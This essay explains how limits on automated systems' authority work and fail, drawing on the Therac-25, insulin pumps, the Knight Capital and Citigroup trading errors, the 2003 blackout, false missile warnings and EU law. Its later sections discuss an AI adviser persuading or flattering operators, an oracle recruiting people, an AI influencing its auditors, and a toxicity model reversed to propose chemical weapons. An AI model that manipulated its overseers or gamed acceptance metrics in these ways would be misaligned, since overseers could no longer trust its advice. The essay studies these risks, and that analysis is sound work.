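### The Therac radiotherapy machines

A limit's reliability also depends on what enforces it. A software limit can contain the same mistake as the program around it, and a person may not respond in time. A mechanical stop or separate circuit can avoid both problems.

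The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Some were fatal, including two in Tyler, Texas.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed a far stronger beam, with a metal target and other equipment in its path. In Tyler, an operator entered X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. A timing fault in the software let the machine fire the strong beam without that equipment in place to weaken it, even though the screen showed the corrected treatment.

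*The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error but also had hardware interlocks, separate devices that blocked unsafe settings. When the software set the machine up wrongly, the interlocks stopped the treatment. At one American hospital, a Therac-20 kept blowing fuses when new students practised on it. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist there realised that the students' irregular typing was triggering the same error, which had only blown fuses on the Therac-20.

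The Therac-25 had some hardware protection. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes an interlock system that could remove power after a hardware malfunction, while the computer monitored the system and determined whether to prevent, pause or suspend treatment. But the manufacturer had removed some of the older machine's independent protection and relied on software instead. A faulty program therefore controlled both the beam and part of the protection against it.

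The pause was also a weak limit, because an operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. The machine often stopped for minor reasons and displayed error codes that operators couldn't interpret, so they got used to pressing the key. In the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed it after an unexplained error, and the patient received a second overdose. Each overdose ended too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

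The Therac-20's interlocks prevented injuries, but they also hid evidence that the software was faulty. Its years without an accident reflected the software and interlocks working together, so they couldn't show what the software would do alone. Before deciding whether to relax a limit, an owner should count how often the program has run into it, which requires recording every such event.

Independent limits also help against mistakes that better programming can't fix. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out a condition or handle it badly. The problem with MCAS was in its requirements. It repeated its movements as designed, so its code would have passed a test against those requirements.

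Hardware backups have become harder to keep separate from software. In her 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A buyer who hears that a machine has a backup should therefore ask what controls the backup.

### Three levels of authority over insulin

Diabetes technology has, in stages, given computers more authority over insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood sugar (glucose). Too much insulin can make them unconscious or kill them within hours. If they get too little, their glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

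At the advisory level, a program recommends doses or pump settings. Revital Nimri and colleagues tested one in a trial published in 2020, with 108 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. For six months, half had their settings adjusted using recommendations from an AI-based program, while specialist doctors adjusted the settings of the other half. The first group spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range and the second spent 51.6%, which met the trial's test for the program being no worse than the doctors. Because the program only made recommendations, it could not respond if a patient's glucose fell overnight.

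An insulin pump's suspend function stops delivery when a glucose sensor under the skin shows a reading below a set threshold, but it can't add insulin. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested this in a three-month trial of 247 people, published in 2013. People with the function had about 32% fewer episodes of low glucose at night than people using the same kind of pump and sensor without it. Average glucose over the period was about the same in both groups.

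The direction limit stops the computer from pumping in too much insulin, which is the quickest way it could kill someone. The computer could still give too little, so the pump in the trial also had a duration limit and resumed delivery after two hours if the user did nothing. In early versions of this function, the pump then ran normally for four hours before it could suspend again. A sensor stuck on a low reading could therefore cause the pump to withhold at most about a third of the background insulin. MCAS had a five-second pause after each reset but no comparable limit on how much it could do over a longer period.

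More recent systems also add insulin. In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial in which 112 people used an automated system and 56 used a pump and sensor without it. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. The system continually adjusted the background insulin supply and could give an extra correction dose up to once an hour, but users still had to enter their meals. Each automatic correction is limited to 6 units. That may be a moderate dose for a large adult, but it could be dangerous for a small child, so the system also needs limits based on the person's usual insulin needs and the insulin still working in their body.

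These trials show that more authority can improve average results, but they were too small to measure the worst case. The automated group in the 2019 trial had 112 people for half a year, or 56 person-years of use. If the program caused a severe overdose once in 1,000 person-years, a trial of that size would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The trials also used different patients, measures and comparison groups, so their figures don't show how much benefit each extra step of authority adds.

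Some of the rarer problems show up in recalls. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the fault. A person who sees a falsely low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin. A pump relying on that reading would also wrongly withhold insulin, and limiting the pump to suspending delivery does not prevent this error.

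Two other recalls concerned phone apps. In 2023 Insulet found that its Omnipod 5 app for Android could drop a decimal point if a user typed it first, so an intended dose of .5 units became 5. The user still had to confirm the dose, but that only helped if they noticed the missing point. A maximum dose of 3 units would have blocked the error even if they didn't. In 2024 Tandem recalled an iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. Its repeated connections drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries. Limits on each dose didn't help because the problem was the app's effect on the battery, which nobody had designed it to control.

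### A simple controller in reserve

A fixed limit works well when danger depends mainly on the position of one actuator. But whether an aircraft can safely make a steep turn depends on its height, speed and surroundings, so a fixed limit on its controls that was tight enough to prevent every crash would also prevent normal flight.

One solution is runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over before a complex one can cause an accident. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a version called Simplex, in which the complex controller normally runs the system and a decision module chooses between the two. As with a fixed limit, the safety argument doesn't rely on the complex controller, so that controller can be a neural network.

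The argument starts with a set *R* of recoverable states. From any state in *R*, the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module checks the current state *x* at regular intervals. Let Reach(*x*) be every state the system could get to before the module could next hand over control, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime. The module leaves the complex controller in charge only if

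Reach(*x*) ⊆ *R*

which means that all of those states are recoverable. If any of them isn't, the simple controller takes over immediately.

At the dam, flooding starts when the gate is open more than 2 m. Suppose the simple controller just closes the gate. The module checks the opening once a minute, and the motor needs another minute to reverse. If the gate moves at 0.1 m a minute, it could rise another 0.2 m before it starts to close, so the module must take over once the opening passes 1.8 m. With a motor five times faster, the gate could rise another 1 m, so the module must take over at 1 m, which almost halves the range in which the complex program can work freely.

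The simple controller needs a safe action. Closing the gate is safe on a dry day, but in a flood it could send water over the dam. A controller for both situations has to adjust the gate to the water level, which makes it harder to verify. If the reservoir is already too full, every gate opening may cause some damage, and then *R* is empty. Aircraft present a similar difficulty because they can't simply stop.

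The module also needs accurate data on the state of the system. If it had relied on the faulty angle-of-attack sensor in either 737 MAX crash, it would have detected an impending stall and let MCAS push the nose down. Comparing two sensors reveals that one is wrong, but not which one. This is enough for MCAS, because the safe response is to leave the stabiliser alone. A system that must keep acting usually needs a third sensor or some other way to tell which reading to trust.

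Finally, the calculation has to allow for delays and for disturbances such as gusts of wind. The module must also keep working when the complex controller crashes. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back. If the module returns control as soon as the system is back in *R*, a faulty program may drive the system straight back to the edge, so after a few such episodes the module should keep control and alert a person.

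The F-16 collision-avoidance system in the last section works on this principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. In a narrower example, the flight control computers on Boeing's revised 737 MAX now check each other's stabiliser commands. The FAA reports that this monitor can detect wrong commands and shut them down without relying on the pilots' reaction time. Google's data-centre cooling has a simpler check against limits set by its operators.

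The main drawback is reduced performance. If engineers can't calculate *R* exactly, they have to use a smaller set that they know is safe, and the simple controller will sometimes take over when it doesn't need to. If this happens often, it will annoy users, who may then ask for wider limits.

### Trading orders and Knight Capital

An order sent to a stock exchange can change what a firm owns within milliseconds, and cancelling it stops only the part that hasn't yet traded.

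Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that used a program called a router to send its customers' orders to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, some orders triggered a fault that stopped the router from registering when it had filled them, so it kept sending more. UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that in the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders (about 1,500 a second) while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

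Knight traded more than 397 million shares, or roughly 100 for each order it sent. A limit on order size would probably not have stopped any of these orders. The damage came from the number of orders, as it came from the number of movements with MCAS.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, according to Courthouse News, which quotes the order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

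Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool wasn't connected to order entry, so orders didn't stop automatically when the firm passed its capital thresholds. Advisor.ca reports that an internal system also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and Knight didn't act on them that day. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so the recipients may not have known they were urgent.

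A connected limit could have prevented most of the loss. The two positions add up to $6.65 billion, which is about $148 million for each of the 45 minutes. If they grew steadily, a limit of $200 million would have stopped trading in under 90 seconds. If the loss was proportional to the size of the positions, it would have been around $14 million. (The $200 million is invented, and a real broker might need a higher figure for normal business.)

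### What the US market access rule requires

US regulators had already required such limits. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, the rule is meant to stop brokers from endangering their own finances, those of other market participants and the integrity of trading.

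The broker must check each order before it reaches the exchange. To catch obvious errors, the checks should reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. To limit total exposure, they should also reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The broker must keep these controls under its own authority so that customers can't switch them off.

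The SEC doesn't set the thresholds. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to limit the risk, and brokers choose figures to suit their business. This is sensible, because a limit that suits a small broker would stop a large one from working. But it also lets a firm have a limit that is too high to reduce the risk much, or one that no system enforces.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule. Knight lacked, among other controls, a comparison between the orders entering its router and those leaving it. A program that only compared these two numbers could have detected the fault almost immediately, without using any information about share prices. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, draws the related lesson that a firm needs controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

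### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA (2024), one of the two British regulators that investigated, the trader entered the figure in the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion.

The software responded with 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which nobody could override. Others were soft warnings, and the trader overrode all of them. The FCA found that the trader could dismiss the alert without scrolling down to read the rest, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*.

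| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Amount blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
| Amount sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Two of the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the $255 billion that was blocked. They worked where the warnings had failed, which is the usual argument for hard limits. But the remaining order was still more than 3,000 times too large. The FCA found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket.

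The algorithm was designed to sell the basket in portions over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice and cancel the order after less than 1% of the $189 billion had sold. This rate limit may have prevented more harm than the hard blocks, though it was meant to get better prices and helped only because the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup's monitoring was too slow in passing its alerts to the right people.

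The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking a rule that requires effective risk controls on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### How limits fail

Citigroup's blocks were too loose for the trade in question. Owners have a reason to set limits wide, because the limits must allow the largest action that could be legitimate. For example, a dam's gate may need to open 3 m during a flood. A permanent stop at 2 m would then be unsafe, but a stop at 3 m would let the gate open far enough to cause a flood on a dry day.

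One way around this is to combine limits with approval. The spillway program might open the gate to 1 m on its own, need the operator's approval to go further, and be unable to go beyond 3 m. The operator would then review only a few unusual requests, which leaves more time for each. Another way is to vary the limit with conditions, as the revised MCAS does to preserve enough elevator control for the current flight. A variable limit can be tighter most of the time, but it depends on sensors and calculations that may be wrong.

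A limit that is safe at first can also become unsafe when someone raises it. An international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans or some of the safety documents to cover the wider use of MCAS at low speeds. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief engineer who approved MCAS, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

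When Boeing raised the limit from 0.6° to 2.5°, the old analysis of what pilots could handle no longer applied. Boeing had treated the change as an adjustment to an existing system, but for estimating the worst case it was closer to a new system. An owner can guard against relying on an outdated analysis by recording the reason for each limit next to its value and requiring anyone who raises the limit to repeat the analysis. The owner can also require a new analysis for changes that leave the limit alone but make it less protective, such as fitting a faster motor.

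Finally, a limit may measure the wrong total. Knight held $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, but its purchases and sales partly cancelled out, so a limit on the difference between them would have counted only about $350 million. The firm could lose money on both the stocks it had bought and those it had sold, so a limit on the sum would have captured far more of the risk.

A limit that resets at a fixed time can cause the same problem. If the spillway program may release a fixed volume of water each calendar day, it can release the full amount just before midnight and again just after, sending two days' allowance down the river in an hour. Limiting the volume released in any 24-hour period would prevent this, provided that restarting the computer doesn't reset the count to zero.

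## How much harm can a system do that controls nothing?

The limits in the last section restrict what a system can move, but an alarm, a molecule-design program or a chatbot may move nothing. Such systems can still cause harm because people act on their output, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* rates the potential for harm as relatively limited when a system only makes recommendations. The harm can happen in three ways. The output can be false or missing, so that people misjudge a dangerous situation. It can be correct and help someone who wants to do harm. Or it can persuade its reader to do something they would otherwise have refused.

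### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio, lost the program that alerted its operators to important changes on the grid. The program was conventional software and didn't switch anything on or off. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what followed.

| Time | Event |
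|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Technical staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
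| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technical staff that something is seriously wrong with the computers |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnects under heavy load, and failures start to spread |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the total U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

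The backup server failed because the alarm program moved onto it while still stalled, so the backup had the same fault as the server it replaced.

The operators had other evidence. The rest of FirstEnergy's monitoring system was still collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring companies. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had disconnected earlier, and the operator answered that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem. A nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinator also called. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid reading, which also showed that something was wrong, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

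This is an extreme example of an error of omission. The operators took the lack of alarms on their screens as evidence that the grid was fine, and dismissed people who could see that it wasn't because of it.

According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the affected area. The operators had an hour to do this after the first line failed, but for most of that time they didn't know they needed to.

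NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the industry body responsible for grid reliability, blames the blackout on the decisions of people and organisations and rejects the idea that the alarm failure caused it. They had let trees grow into the lines, for example, and the technical staff who knew about the failed servers didn't tell the operators. This is a fair judgement about responsibility, and the operators might not have acted in time even with a working alarm, since they had little training for emergencies. But a worst-case estimate for an alarm has to include what people will fail to do if it fails silently, whoever is to blame.

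Restricting the alarm program's authority couldn't have helped, because the program had none. Much of the damage came through automatic devices elsewhere on the grid. Protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit, responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected one line after another. A relay disconnected the fourth line this way, and the Task Force notes that it worked as designed.

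More direct control might have helped. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and the Task Force's modelling suggests that one triggered by low voltage might have reduced the overloads that spread the failures. Fast automatic cuts in demand helped most of New England keep its power.

A cheaper safeguard is to warn operators when the alarm itself stops working. FirstEnergy's system had no way to do this when its alarm function stopped. At the dam, the spillway program could show the age of the latest reading on its screen and sound a separate buzzer if no new reading arrived for a minute.

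### Warnings of attacks that weren't happening

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet nuclear missiles heading for the United States (UPI, 2019). A technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise into a working NORAD computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

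Some people may not have seen through the false display. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles and reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with a decision after six minutes not to retaliate, unless different officials reached different conclusions. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to phone the president when the warning turned out to be false.

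People acted on the display alone, but only in ways they could undo, such as having bomber crews board their planes. The irreversible step had to wait for confirmation from the satellites, which didn't depend on the NORAD computer.

On 3 June 1980 the screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, reports that these jumps suggested to the operators that the alarm was false, and that a faulty computer chip caused it. The operators would not have had this clue if the chip had produced a steady count of 200 missiles.

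In the third case, a Soviet satellite warning system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Ground radar also showed nothing, although it could only have detected missiles later in their flight. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

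The political climate made this judgement harder. Many senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show. In an earlier speech, the head of the KGB had said the agency's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for such a strike.

These are the strongest cases for keeping a person between a computer and an irreversible action. If the warnings had launched missiles directly, any of them could have started a nuclear war. As at the Allegheny hotline, people had information that the computer didn't. In 1979 that information came from the satellites. Petrov had radar data and a clear idea of what an attack should look like.

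Three refusals are weak evidence of how often people would refuse to act on a false warning. They are statistically compatible with people failing to refuse up to 63% of the time. The record is also biased, because a launch in response to a false warning might have left nobody alive to compile it.

When a disaster is rare, a reviewer has good reason to doubt any single warning of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that false warnings come once a year and real attacks once in 1,000 years. A warning on its own is then false about 99.9% of the time. The same rarity works against an operator when an alarm fails silently, because a quiet screen is right on almost every day. FirstEnergy's operators had good reason to trust theirs until the afternoon its alarms failed. Silence also gave them no reason to look for confirmation, as a false alarm would have.

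### Correct answers in the wrong hands

In 2022 the drug discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and his colleagues reported an experiment with a narrow model that proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. When they reversed this objective, in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

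The model only produced a list of molecules, and its predictions may be wrong. To turn the list into a weapon, someone would still have to work out how to make one of the molecules, get ingredients that governments restrict, produce it in quantity without being poisoned, and find a way to use it against people.

The danger added by such a list depends on whether finding a molecule was the hard part. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group without the model has a 50% chance of finding a suitable molecule and a 1% chance of completing everything else. Its overall chance is 0.5%, and a model that always found a suitable molecule would only double that to 1%. The real difference may be smaller, since effective chemical weapons have been public knowledge for decades. The list would matter most to a group that already had a skilled laboratory.

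The worst case is still severe, whatever authority the model has. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, and that it may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Aguirre makes an exception for expert virology systems for the same reason.

In cases like these, the user carries out the physical action. Someone who wanted to flood the valley could use the spillway program's model of the river to find the most damaging gate opening, and then open the gate by hand. A steel stop that keeps the gate from opening past 2 m would prevent this, but disconnecting the program from the motor wouldn't. Restrictions on dangerous chemical ingredients work similarly, since they apply whether the recipe came from a model or a textbook.

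The owner of such a system can also limit who uses it, restrict what it will answer, and record requests. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI services to help people who intend harm in ways nobody has yet imagined, but also to help others detect and defend against them. He doesn't estimate which effect will be larger.

### The argument over tools and oracles

There is an older dispute about whether an AI system that only gives advice could manipulate the person it advises. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

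In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps works out the fastest route but doesn't steer the car, and a driver who dislikes the route can ignore it. He argued that even a very powerful AI could work like this, so that people could examine its plans before acting on them.

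Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, replied later that year that a driver can check a route because routes are simple and everyone understands travel time. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the system would have to choose which plans to show and which consequences to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, and giving an AI that knowledge is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. The person reading the plan might also approve a harmful step without recognising the harm.

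The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several AI designs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out commands, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for instructions. He considered oracles easier to contain than the other two, and noted that people could check some answers and compare answers from several oracles. But an oracle could give its owner enormous power, with little protection against misuse. He also had doubts about tools without goals of their own. To solve hard problems, such a tool would have to search a huge range of solutions, and it might find one that met the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted.

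According to Drexler, Bostrom also worried that an oracle might recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler says this would require the ability to model the outside world, make plans and communicate with people.

Drexler's own answer concerns what developers train an adviser to do. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *q*, and the result is worth *V* if they follow it and nothing if they don't. An adviser trained to produce good results will maximise

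*qV*

and it can raise this by making the advice more persuasive. Honest advice with *V* at 100 and *q* at 50% scores 50. Advice that exaggerates the merits of a worse option, with *V* at 80 and *q* at 90%, scores 72. If developers instead score advice only by how well it works when someone follows it, they maximise *V* alone. The honest advice then wins by 100 to 80, and persuasion earns nothing.

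This result is useful but hard to apply, because developers need to know how advice would turn out if followed, and the clients who follow it may differ from those who don't. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may prevail even when it is harmful, much as false news can attract more attention than true news.

The formula is part of Drexler's larger proposal for a collection of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would be built for a bounded task, and other systems would criticise and test its work. Together, these systems could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services. Drexler accepts that they might interact in ways that resemble an agent nobody designed, and leaves the conditions for avoiding this to further research.

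He also expects people to keep control of major decisions. Direct control has the advantage of speed in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but a system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan them and make "a quick, gut choice". Such a choice is weak protection against a false warning, because every option might rest on the same mistaken belief that an attack had begun.

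### What carries over to narrow systems

Most of this debate concerns systems with very broad abilities, and several of its arguments fail for the spillway program. If the program displays one gate opening between 0 and 6 m, in steps of 0.1 m, it has only 61 possible outputs, or about six bits. It can't flatter the operator, choose which consequences to mention or talk anyone into helping it. It also has no model of the operator to plan with. So Bostrom's worry about recruitment doesn't apply to it, and neither does the part of Yudkowsky's reply about choosing what to tell people.

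A narrow output doesn't make a false message harmless, however. A missile warning needs only one bit, for attack or no attack.

Some arguments also apply well to narrow systems. People can fail to check a narrow system's answer, as many radiologists did when they accepted wrong grades for mammograms. The molecule model illustrates Bostrom's concern about misuse on a small scale. A narrow search can also meet its criterion in an unwanted way, such as keeping the reservoir at its ideal level by suddenly releasing water that endangers people downstream.

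Drexler's point about incentives also applies. Suppose the dam's owner retrains the program to reduce how many of its recommendations operators reject. It might learn to suggest whatever the operators already wanted to do. If it also produced the displayed forecast, it might learn to exaggerate the flood risk before recommending a large opening. It could learn either behavior from records of which recommendations were accepted or rejected, without any understanding of people. Drexler notes that companies already use AI to make games more addictive, which doesn't require a general system either.

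### How persuasive are chatbots?

The best recent evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

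The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved views by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

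In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner had made things up.

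Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, whereas most people wouldn't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot.

All the AI systems in the study were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The fundraising experiment gave one of them a bounded task, but the model's ability to hold a conversation came from its general training. So the results are not evidence that a narrow system could persuade anyone. But they matter if an owner connects a narrow system to a general chatbot to explain its recommendations. An operator who used to see a single figure would then quickly receive many arguments for approving a recommendation, some of them possibly false.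 Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people responsible for auditing it.

In the experiment with length and speed, restricting how much a chatbot could write, and how quickly, reduced its influence without any change to the model, which suggests a practical way to limit that influence. The restricted chatbot was still about as persuasive as a well-coached debater.

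### Which harms does a restriction on actuators remove?

Limiting an actuator restricts everyone who might use it, including an operator who believes a false reading, whereas keeping a program away from the actuator restricts only the program.

| Source of harm | If the program can't move the actuator | If the actuator itself has a limit | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Removes the harm if someone checks and refuses | Limits the harm | Evidence from a separate source |
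| Silence | Leaves the harm | Helps only if inaction is safe | A signal that the alarm has failed, and automatic protection |
| Information for misuse | Leaves the harm | Limits harm done through that actuator | Controls on access and materials |
| Persuasion | Leaves the harm | Limits what a persuaded person can do with it | Limits on the length and speed of messages |

Among these harms, a program's lack of authority can prevent only those from a false alarm, and only if someone refuses to act on it. A steel stop covers more cases, because it still works when the operator is mistaken, malicious or persuaded. But it doesn't help when the program misses a flood and the gate needs to be opened. The dam then needs either a person with a separate gauge or a second device that can open the gate by itself.

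## Where do laws draw the line between advice and decision?

A program that only gives advice can still determine what happens to someone, so lawmakers regulating automated decisions have to define when advice counts as a decision. Some rules depend on a system's intended role and others on how much it influences the outcome in practice, so the same system's advice can count as a decision under one rule but not under another.

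Suppose an employer buys scores for job applicants from an outside company and uses them to choose whom to interview. A recruiter has each applicant's file and is free to reject the score, but follows it in 98 cases out of 100. The recruiter might be reading every file and usually agreeing with the score, or copying the score without reading anything.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

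Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidance they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone who can change the decision, so an employee's signature alone does not take a decision outside the rule.

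The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, went further. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

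Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

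This moves the legal decision from the bank to SCHUFA. A loan officer's later involvement doesn't make the score any less automated. The court worried that under a narrower reading, an applicant could get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The court left the German court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome, but the human reviewer may also follow the score.

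The job score would probably count as a decision too, although the ruling concerns credit agencies. The court did not specify how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A supplier's score could be a decision when one employer uses it and only information when another does. If the employer calculated the score itself, the case would probably depend on whether the recruiter's review was more than a formality.

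### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must be intended for one of four purposes:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
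- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment

Despite its wording, this test mostly concerns the system's formal role rather than its actual influence. The supplier applies it before anyone uses the system, based on what the supplier intends the system to do.

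The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. The job score profiles people, so it is high-risk even if every recruiter ignores it. A listed system's influence on decisions matters only if it doesn't profile anyone. The spillway program may be one such system, since the list also covers safety components in the supply of water. Recommending a gate opening would be hard to classify as a preparatory task, because the Act's examples of those are tasks such as indexing and translating files. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how to classify systems under Article 6, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

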